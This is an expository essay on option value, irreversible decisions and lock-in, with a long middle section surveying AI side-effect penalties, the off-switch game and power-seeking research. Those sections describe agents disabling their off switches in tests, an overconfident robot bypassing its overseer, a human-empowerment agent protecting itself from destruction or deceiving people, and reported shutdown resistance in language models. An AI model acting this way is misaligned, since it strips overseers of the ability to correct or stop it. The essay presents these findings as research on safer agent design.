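*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) points out that delay can help only if the decision-maker will know more later or if acting will become more worthwhile. Otherwise, they will face the same decision again with the same information and less time. Delay also does gradual harm, and sometimes it means missing a deadline.

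Expecting new information does not by itself justify a delay. Pindyck describes a factory that makes one widget a year, forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. If the factory costs $800, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386, because the firm can choose not to build if the price falls to $50. If the factory costs $600, building now is worth $500 and waiting is worth $477. Waiting loses a year's income in both cases, but with the cheaper factory the firm avoids a smaller loss if the price falls. Building now and waiting are worth the same when the factory costs about $642.

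MichaelA also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Some effects fade if nobody keeps them going, and others would have happened later anyway. For example, a company that publishes a risky idea can't make people forget it. But if three other groups were about to publish the same idea, the company has mainly made it public sooner.

### When better information favours using up the option

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that expecting to learn more doesn't always make it better to keep more options open. According to *Option Value and Flexibility*, Arrow, Fisher and Henry's original result in favor of keeping options open depends on benefits that can be split into one part for each decision. Epstein allowed today's decision to directly change what later decisions are worth.

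Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a drug. Next week, one of its two distant wards will have an outbreak and need three doses, which the hospital must send in advance. If the hospital won't know which ward is at risk, it has to hold back six doses, three for each ward. If it will find out in time, it needs to hold back only three, so it can use seven doses today instead of four. Using a dose can't be undone, but the hospital is right to be less cautious when it expects better information, because it no longer needs a reserve for the ward that won't have the outbreak.

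De Lara explains which way the effect goes. Let $a$ be the size of the first commitment, such as the number of doses used today. Let $W_1(a)$ be the expected total benefit if good information is coming, and $W_0(a)$ the benefit if it isn't. Then

$$W_1(a)=W_0(a)+\big[W_1(a)-W_0(a)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the value of the information, given that the decision-maker has already committed to $a$. If this value falls as $a$ rises, expecting information is a reason to commit less (the precautionary effect), and if it rises with $a$, a reason to commit more. In the hospital, the information is worth nothing after four doses, because the remaining six cover both wards anyway. After seven doses it is worth a great deal, because it determines whether the last three go to the right place.

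Epstein's condition tests this without a separate calculation for each possible source of news. The decision-maker subtracts the best expected result after a small commitment from the best expected result after a large one. Both results depend on the probabilities they hold when making the second choice. Better information favours the smaller commitment if the difference is a concave function of those probabilities, and the larger one if it is convex. Often it is neither, and the condition gives no answer.

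Later researchers looked for conditions that are easier to check. De Lara reports that Ulph and Ulph studied a risk-neutral planner in a model of global warming, and that Gollier, Jullien and Treich found conditions on how a risk-averse planner values later benefits. De Lara's own condition is roughly that one choice must leave the planner every option the other would, plus a separate set of extra options. If the smaller commitment does this, information is worth more after it, because the planner can use that information to choose among the extra options. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly concludes that the irreversibility effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

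In practice, it therefore helps to ask what the news would change after each possible first step. The answer is simple for a single batch of records, because news is useless once the batch is gone, but it may not be simple for a shared stock of money, medicine or staff time.

### What a small trial changes

A planner who chooses only between acting and waiting may miss the best option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a company considering an AI system: deploy it now at a large sunk cost, wait a year to see how much AI improves, or run a limited pilot and decide in a year.

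A working system earns $k \times m$, where $k$ is the company's skill and $m$ is the quality of the AI. Skill includes knowing which tasks to automate and how to check the results. The company starts with $k=0.8$, $m$ is 1 today, and deployment costs 2. A pilot costs 0.12, earns nothing directly and raises $k$ to 1.2.

After a year of waiting, deployment pays only if AI quality has reached $2/0.8=2.5$. After a pilot, it pays from $2/1.2$, or about 1.67. If Tewari's company expects AI quality to be 1.8 on average, with considerable uncertainty, the pilot will probably turn an unprofitable deployment into a profitable one. The three choices are worth:

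| Share of later AI progress that a system installed now can use | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

At 20%, the company would wait if it had not considered a pilot. At 80%, it should deploy immediately, because it can keep improving the system without paying the full cost again. The best choice changes at about 48%. The pilot would be better than waiting at any cost up to about 0.22.

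Faster progress can favour a pilot over early deployment. If expected AI quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and an installed system can use only 20% of the progress, the value of deploying now rises by 0.11 and that of the pilot by 0.61. Tewari also accounts for rivals by subtracting the cost of entering the market later. If an installed system can use 40% of the progress, deploying now is worth 0.054, and the pilot is no longer the best choice if the delay costs more than about 0.063.

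Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and he chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real returns. The model assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from the pilot. It also assumes that the company can lose no more than the pilot's cost. When mistakes are permanent, this second assumption is the first to check, because a pilot that sends real emails or deletes real files is a small deployment, and some of its effects may last.

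A pilot can also test the wrong thing. If a company lets its agent delete ten batches and gets no complaints for a month, it has learned something about whether its staff need the deleted material, but very little about whether the company will need it for lawsuits that may come in five years.

Hiding the batches would be a better trial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone on the staff will need a batch, and the company would normally hear of only half of such needs in time. As calculated before, waiting is then worth $2 and deleting now is worth $5. If the company hides the batch, so that anyone who wants it has to ask, it might hear of 90% of the needs in time. Waiting would then be worth $7.60, which is $2.60 more than deleting now, so the company should hide the batch first if doing so costs less than $2.60.

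Tewari recommends deciding before a pilot begins which results will lead to deployment and which will end the pilot. Without such a rule, a pilot can keep costing money indefinitely. The company might restore the hidden batch at the first valid request, and delete it after six months if no such request, or anything else, has come up.

### Sorting a case into act, test, wait or refuse

These results suggest an order of questions for any act that may be irreversible:

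1. **Could the act cause a loss that later success can't make up for?** If so, compare its probability with the share of the lifetime risk allowed for this act. If the probability is too high, or nobody can estimate it, refuse until a safeguard such as a tested backup lowers it. If doing nothing could also cause such a loss, compare the two risks instead of assuming that inaction is safe.
2. **What would later news change?** If no likely news would change the decision, and the value of acting won't improve with time, there is nothing to wait for. Act if acting is better than never acting, and otherwise refuse.
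3. **What does delay cost, and what does it close off?** Count lost income, rivals, deadlines and damage that becomes permanent in the meantime. If a cheap step would keep the choice open, take it now.
4. **Can a trial provide the news sooner or more reliably?** The trial must be reversible, or its possible losses must be small, and it must test the thing that might go wrong. Test if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the trial costs.
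5. **Is acting now worth more than waiting?** For a choice between two dates, compare the two values directly. For a choice that stays open, use the threshold. Act if the benefit is high enough, and otherwise wait and set a date or an event that will reopen the question.

Applied to a company's records, the questions might give these answers:

| Case | Answer | Estimate that matters most |
|---|---|---|
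| Old invoices with a 2% chance of being needed and a loss of $150 | Act: delete | The chance of needing them |
| Staff files with a 10% chance of being needed, where the company hears of half the needs in time | Test: hide them first | How many needs the trial reveals |
| Tax records under an audit that ends next month | Wait until it ends | Whether the audit will settle the question |
| Contracts that might decide a ruinous lawsuit, with no tested backup | Refuse to delete | The chance of the lawsuit |
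| Files on a service that closes on Friday | Act: copy them | Whether the copy is complete |

A planner can find which estimate matters most by changing one at a time and seeing how far it must move to change the decision. For the batch with a 10% chance of being needed, waiting was better than deleting if the company was sure to hear of any need in time. Deleting becomes better if the chance of needing the batch falls to 7.1%, the loss falls from $150 to $110, the storage fee rises from $10 to about $13.60, or the chance of hearing in time falls to 71%. These changes range from 27% to 36%, so the decision is about equally sensitive to all four estimates.

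The company should therefore measure how often it hears that a batch is needed before the files are gone, because it has probably never checked. It can already read the storage fee off a bill and estimate the chance of needing a batch from past requests.

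## Writing the value of open options into an agent's objective

The company could compare deleting with waiting because it had put a price on each lost batch. An agent's designers may leave such a price out of its objective because they forgot it or don't know it yet. If the records agent's reward counts only the storage fees it saves, the agent will delete everything, and correcting the reward later won't bring the files back.

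*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a game with several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct their mistakes. To do well over the whole game, the agent must still be able to achieve the correct objective once it receives it. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent can preserve this ability without knowing the correct objective. For example, a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases, and the correct goal may be one of them.

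Researchers have therefore added a reward term that penalizes an agent for closing off options in general. Like the shadow tax on development, this penalty accounts for a value that the agent would otherwise ignore.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

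$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline, the state that would result from some default course of events. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

An obvious choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, but this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would then pay nothing extra for setting the kitchen on fire. Relative reachability instead looks at every state $s$ that the agent might want to reach:

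$$d=\frac1M\sum_{s}\big[R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\big]_+ .$$

$M$ is the number of states, and the subscript $+$ again means that negative differences count as zero. In the simplest version, $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability of getting from state $x$ to state $y$ under any policy. (A discounted version gives less credit for slow routes.) If nothing happens by chance, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

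Suppose the records agent looks after three batches, each of which it can delete but not restore. There are eight possible states, because each batch either exists or doesn't. If the baseline is to keep everything, the penalties are:

| Batches deleted | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Penalty for losing the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
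| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Both moves make the starting state unreachable, so an agent penalized only for that took the short route and jammed the box in the corner. An agent penalized using relative reachability took the longer route.

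### Attainable utility preservation

States may be a poor measure of what people care about, and comparing every pair of them quickly becomes impractical. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$ instead, which the designer may generate at random:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

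$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could earn from $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent is penalized for any change in its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, including an improvement.

One example has a single batch, a discount factor of 0.9 and two auxiliary goals. The first goal gives a reward of 1 at every step when the batch exists, and the second gives a reward of 1 at every step when the batch's storage space is free.

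| Auxiliary goal | Value after deleting | Value after doing nothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch exists | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| The space is free | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

Nearly all the penalty comes from the first goal, because the agent can free the space at any later step but can never restore the batch. Dividing the total change of 9.9 by 18.1 gives about 0.55. Multiplying that by $\lambda=0.67$, Turner and colleagues' default, gives a penalty of 0.37, so the agent deletes the batch only if deletion earns a one-off reward greater than that.

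A 2019 experiment tested AUP in five grid worlds. Each contained a side effect to avoid, such as jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling the agent's off switch. The agent could earn a reward of 1 for its task, and the experimenters subtracted a hidden penalty of 2 if it caused the side effect. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and 30 random auxiliary goals got the best result in all five. An ordinary learning agent failed three.

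Five random goals were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. But when they raised $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal would have ended the episode, making every auxiliary goal unattainable and leaving the agent with a negative reward of $1-\lambda$.

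Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. In a task where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In another task it caused about three quarters of the ordinary agent's side effects, and in a third it caused 63% of them and earned less reward. When the penalty was large enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

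Turner and colleagues also warn that AUP shapes an agent's final behaviour, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes while it is learning. If the agent were trained on the only copy of the company's files, AUP would not protect them while it learned.

### Rewards for possible future tasks

Both penalties started as plausible ways to measure lost options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar term from a simple assumption. After the current task, somebody will give the agent another one in the same surroundings, without a reset. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for being ready:

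$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that goal from state $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, where the discount factor $\gamma$ serves as the chance that the task continues.

This reward can lead an agent to interfere with other people. Suppose a customer in a sushi restaurant is about to eat a dish, and the agent can either let the customer eat or keep the dish away forever. The next task is equally likely to need the dish uneaten or eaten. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, letting the customer eat brings later extra rewards worth 0.45, because only one of the two tasks remains possible. Keeping the dish away brings 0.855, because both do, so an agent with nothing else to do would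 take the customer's food.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating a second agent that does nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future goal only when both agents could reach it, so $N_i(s)$ becomes $\max(N_i(s),N_i(s'))$, where $s'$ is the second agent's state. The second agent can't restore an eaten dish, so the task that needs the dish no longer earns credit. Keeping the dish from the customer is now worth 0.405, while letting the customer eat is still worth 0.45. They prove that in a deterministic environment, an agent with no other reward never gains by departing from the default.

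The future-task method was compared with a reward for being able to return to the starting state, in variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agent had to collect coins, which then disappeared, so it could not return to the starting state and lost that reward however it moved the boxes. The agent trained with this reward pushed every box into an irreversible position, two in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger. The future-task agent left both boxes movable in the smaller puzzle, but the exact calculation ran out of memory in the larger one. A neural approximation worked in both, averaging 0.53 side effects per episode in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger.

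### What counts as the default

All three methods compare the agent's effects with a default, and each way of defining it can cause its own kind of bad behaviour:

| The agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state in which it started | It blocks changes that other people make |
| What would have happened if it had never acted | It undoes the good its task has done |
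| What would have happened if it had skipped its last action | It ignores damage it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems in 2018, scoring agents on a scale from 0 for undesired behaviour to 1 for desired behaviour. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state scored 0 because it took the dish off the conveyor belt.

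In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt and break. The agent was penalized for any difference from what would have happened if it had never acted. The vase would have broken in that case, so the agent was penalized at every later step while the vase stayed intact. It therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action removed this incentive, because the agent was then penalized for the rescue only once.

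The third default needs a forecast, since a vase dropped from a tall building is still intact one step later. Even with a perfect forecast, the agent can have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in their 2020 paper with an agent that has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

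An agent that compares the world with how it would be had the agent never acted does close the door, but it also puts the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases it undoes its own action, and only the task's purpose makes closing the door helpful and returning the vase perverse. Krakovna and colleagues propose including this purpose in the task reward. If the agent earns a reward for every moment the vase is intact, and not just for the rescue, breaking the vase no longer benefits the agent. The designer then has to describe what the task should achieve, which is easier than listing everything that might go wrong.

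Doing nothing may also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent does nothing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if a storage service closes on Friday and the default is to do nothing, the records agent gets almost no penalty for deleting the files on Thursday.

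### Treating every option as equally valuable

In the example with three batches, the first deletion adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. In a larger collection, the tenth would add less than 0.001. This is because the first deletion rules out half of all possible combinations of files, and each later one rules out half of what is left. An agent whose task requires a few deletions therefore has little reason to avoid deleting the rest. The formula also gives the same penalty for deleting an old canteen menu as for deleting a contract that might decide a lawsuit.

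Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which a system could learn from human feedback. This would help, but each weight is a judgement about what matters, and the penalty was supposed to work without such judgements. If the designers forgot that contracts might matter in court, they may also forget to give contracts a high weight.

AUP also penalizes gains, not just losses, which makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want, such as freeing storage space that nobody needs for anything else.

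Researchers have only just begun applying these ideas to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have looked for side effects mostly when evaluating these agents, and much less when training them. None of the agents trained for that paper learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP's penalty to language models and adjusted its weight to keep the long-run rate of violations near a target. They say this approach is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

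### The off-switch game

An agent can leave the decision to somebody who knows which options matter, instead of guessing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has a plan worth $U$ to a person. The robot doesn't know $U$, but it tries to do what is best for her. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0.

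A person who knows $U$ allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Proposing the plan is therefore worth $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$, and

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb E[U],0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her. As with waiting for news about a batch of records, it is better to learn before choosing.

Suppose $U$ is equally likely to be $+10$ or $-8$. Going ahead is worth $\tfrac12\cdot10-\tfrac12\cdot8=1$ on average. Proposing the plan is worth $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot0=5$, so the robot would lose 4 by disabling its off switch.

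The result depends on a connection between the person's decision and the value of the plan. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, proposing would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to go ahead. Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whatever the plan is worth. Proposing is then worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot10(1-e)-\tfrac12\cdot8e=5-9e.$$

If she is wrong 20% of the time, the expected value of deferring to her is 3.2, still much better than the 1 from going ahead. Going ahead becomes better only when she is wrong more than 44% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes do less harm, because people make more of them when less is at stake. They don't think an agent should always defer. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool.

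An overconfident agent will defer only to a much more reliable person. Suppose the robot wrongly puts the probability that the plan is good at 99%. It then expects 9.82 from going ahead and $9.9-9.98e$ from proposing the plan to a person with error rate $e$, so it bypasses her if it thinks she is wrong more than about 0.8% of the time. If her true error rate is 5%, the robot earns 1 on average by going ahead, when proposing would have earned 4.55, yet its own estimate tells it that it chose correctly. If the robot is completely certain that the plan is good, it has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake.

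A robot that is as unsure as possible can't tell which plans are worth proposing, so maximizing its uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Further uncertainty made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide by itself.

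Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) added a penalty for communicating, and again found that the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extended the choice between acting and asking to many successive states, where the incentive to ask comes from learned rewards.

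The manager's veto is very valuable to the records agent when she knows something the agent doesn't, such as that a customer has complained. If the only question is whether a court will want the batch in five years, her error rate may be close to 50%, and asking her adds little.

### When the agent protects its own options

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all measure what the agent can still do. Turner and colleagues argued in 2019 that preserving this ability supports alignment, because an agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one after a correction. But being switched off removes nearly all of an agent's options, so an agent that protects its options may have a reason to avoid correction.

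AUP's penalty for gains is meant to prevent this. Suppose people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch greatly improves its ability to pursue almost every auxiliary goal, so AUP penalizes it for doing so. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, and the agent that used it disabled the switch in the 2019 test. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, when the default was never having acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone.

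The protection depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But an agent that looks one step ahead is penalized for a change of only 1 when it disables the switch, because if it did nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step. This is why the simpler version of AUP, which didn't plan ahead, disabled the switch.

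The danger is greater without any penalty. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalized the idea that most goals reward an agent for keeping its options open. In a simplified case, suppose an agent can end up in one of three places through a door on the right, in one of two places through a door on the left, or switched off. It will stay there forever, and the rewards of the six outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best policy goes right with probability 1/2, goes left with probability 1/3 and accepts shutdown with probability 1/6.

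This result holds for most reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Gaining power also isn't always the best choice. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with more power than the other action does (3/4 against 2/3 on the paper's measure) but is less likely to be optimal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that the theorems make shutdown look unattractive for most goals, but finds no extended argument that an agent avoiding shutdown would also gather resources at people's expense. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs strong extra premises. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow has objected that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices, without guaranteeing them. The paper replies that its argument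 needs no assumption about how goals are distributed, but concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown strength.

There is some evidence that real systems resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of an agent's work into shutdown tests, cites a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which unfinished tasks led some leading language models to do so. The study shows a tendency in particular situations, but not that the models were trying to keep their options open.

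An agent can also harm people without resisting anything. Suppose the records agent withdraws a department's access to a batch of files. The staff can no longer use the files, but the agent can still read, move and restore them, so its own options have hardly changed and it receives almost no penalty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this objection to both relative reachability and AUP, and proposes counting people's options instead.

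### Measuring what people can still do

The usual measure of a person's options is empowerment, which comes from information theory. It is the largest amount of information that her actions can carry about the state that follows:

$$\mathfrak E=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

If she can choose among four doors that lead to four different rooms, her empowerment is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no answers to identify one room out of four. If someone rearranges the corridors so that all four doors lead to the same room, her empowerment falls to zero, even though she can still choose among four doors.

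An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without knowing her goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea by training writing assistants to complete only text that a language model can easily predict, such as routine code, and to leave the important decisions to the person.

Counting options doesn't reliably show whether an agent has preserved them. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment doesn't distinguish between keeping an option and replacing it with another. If an agent breaks a vase and provides a plate of sushi, the number of available options may stay the same.

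Helping one person may take options from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can't arrange their own work. They built grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes out of the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared how much influence the bystander had with this assistant and with a reference assistant in the same environment.

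The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, and the assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same. Yang and colleagues kept the simulated people's behaviour fixed, so the results don't cover cases where the bystander adapts or resists.

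### Dividing options among people

An objective that counts everybody's options has to weigh one person's against another's. Heitzig and Potham had outlined such an objective a year earlier, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In the 2026 version, they first estimate $C_h^g$, the discounted probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

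$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g \big(C_h^{g}\big)^{\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With $\zeta=2$, two goals she is certain to achieve give her 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give her 0 bits, although simple addition would rate the two cases equally. The formula uses what a fallible person would actually achieve, so more choice isn't always better. An agent that followed it would avoid offering so many options that people choose badly.

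The formula for a whole population is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

A larger $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. With $\xi=1$, two people with 2 bits each give $P=1$, while one with 4 bits and one with none give about $-0.09$. With $\xi=3$, no gain to seven others who had 1 bit each can justify taking away one person's last bit. The agent favours actions that keep $P$ high over time.

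Heitzig and Potham derive some useful behaviour from this. Their agent would ask for confirmation before an irreversible act, because obeying at once takes away the person's chance to change her mind. In one of their examples, the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, and the agent asks for one confirmation and then obeys.

The agent would usually let people pause it, but it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Counting people's options therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent accepts shutdown. An agent that overestimates how much it helps would protect itself because it calculates that everyone benefits, much like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game.

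The agent might also deceive people to increase their power. If everyone would achieve more by cooperating but expects the others not to, the agent could raise their power by making them believe something false about one another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) would count the same deception as a loss of power, because it defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for such deception and ask for independent attempts to break their approach, which so far rests on theory and small examples.

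Much also depends on what the designers include in the model. Suppose a customer asks the company to delete a file about her, and the company would like to keep it in case of a lawsuit. If the model covers only the company's files, her say over this one may be all the power she has in the model, and losing it reduces her power from 1 bit to 0. If the model also includes 20 bits of unrelated choices in the rest of her life, losing the same say reduces her power from 21 bits to 20. With $\xi=1$, the second loss changes the sum in the formula about a million times less than the first.

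## Recognising lock-in before it is complete

A company can become locked in to an AI system even if nobody takes an irreversible action. Suppose the records agent deletes nothing and only takes over the filing. In the first year, staff stop keeping their own index. In the second, the billing software starts to read the agent's labels. In the third, the filing clerks move to other jobs. The company could have reversed each step within a week of taking it. After three years, going back means rebuilding the index, rewriting the billing software and training new clerks at the same time.

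The company is then close to lock-in, where an arrangement persists because leaving it has become impossible or too costly, even if people know of a better one.

Suppose each month's changes add $2,000 to the cost of going back, and managers review only changes that add more than $5,000, so they never review any. If a better system would be worth $80,000 more than the agent, the company can profitably switch to it during the first 40 months but not afterwards.

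A running total would help, as it did with cost limits that reset every night. But adding up the original estimates for each step isn't enough, because the steps interact. For example, restoring the staff's index is easy until the billing software depends on the agent's labels. Somebody therefore has to re-estimate periodically how much work it would take to undo all the steps together.

### A lead that becomes permanent

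Many technologies become more useful as more people use them, a property economists call increasing returns to adoption. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) studies competition between two such technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is better for them at that moment, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

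Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. Each technology is worth 10 to people who prefer it and 8 to people who don't, plus 0.1 for each person who already uses it. Someone who prefers B will choose A once A is more than 20 users ahead. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

Until that point, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as a random walk that stops at either of two barriers, here a lead of 21 for A or for B. One run might go like this:

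| People who have chosen | Users of A | Users of B | Chance that A takes over | Bonus needed to win back people who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 64% | None |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 83% | None |
| 141 | 81 | 60 | 100% | More than 0.1 |
| 241 | 181 | 60 | 100% | More than 10.1 |

Nobody would have noticed anything special about the 141st choice. A small subsidy for B could have changed the outcome shortly before it, but 100 choices later the subsidy would have had to exceed B's value to its first user. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has very little margin for error, since a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

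In that example, neither technology is better for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 per earlier user of A, and B at 4 plus 0.3 per earlier user of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone after that chooses A too. If 100 people choose in turn, they get 1,495 in total. They would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

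According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that someone who foresees this can profit by preventing it. B's supplier could sell below cost at first and raise the price later. In this example, discounts totalling 63 would be enough to bring in the first 20 users, and later users would choose B without a discount. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, argues more generally that lock-in disappears if consumers coordinate their choices.

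The objection is good if people know early enough what B will be worth. Suppose they find out only after 50 people have chosen A. The other 50 would then get 872.5 in total from A and 567.5 from B, so it is no longer worth starting B for their sake. Puffert thinks most of the historical cases involve imperfect foresight of this kind.

Those cases also vary in strength. Arthur cited a report that the Dvorak keyboard was 35% faster than the standard QWERTY layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and pointed to studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. With so little to gain, staying with QWERTY may be sensible.

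Britain's small coal wagons are a better example of a costly lock-in. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and regulations entitled the wagons' many owners to compensation. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

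### Why leaving takes more than arriving

A company can also be locked in when no network of other users is involved, because it pays both to start and to stop. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) studies a firm whose selling price varies randomly. The firm should enter the market only when the price exceeds its running costs by more than the interest on the cost of entry. Once in, it should leave only when the price falls below its running costs by more than the interest on the cost of exit. Between these two prices, whether the firm is in business depends on its past, an effect called hysteresis.

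Suppose the records agent costs $200,000 to install, $100,000 a year to run and $400,000 to remove, and the interest rate is 5%. If the yearly benefit never changed, the company should install the agent if that benefit is above $110,000, and remove it only if the benefit is below $80,000. At $95,000, the company should keep the agent if it already has it, but shouldn't install it otherwise.

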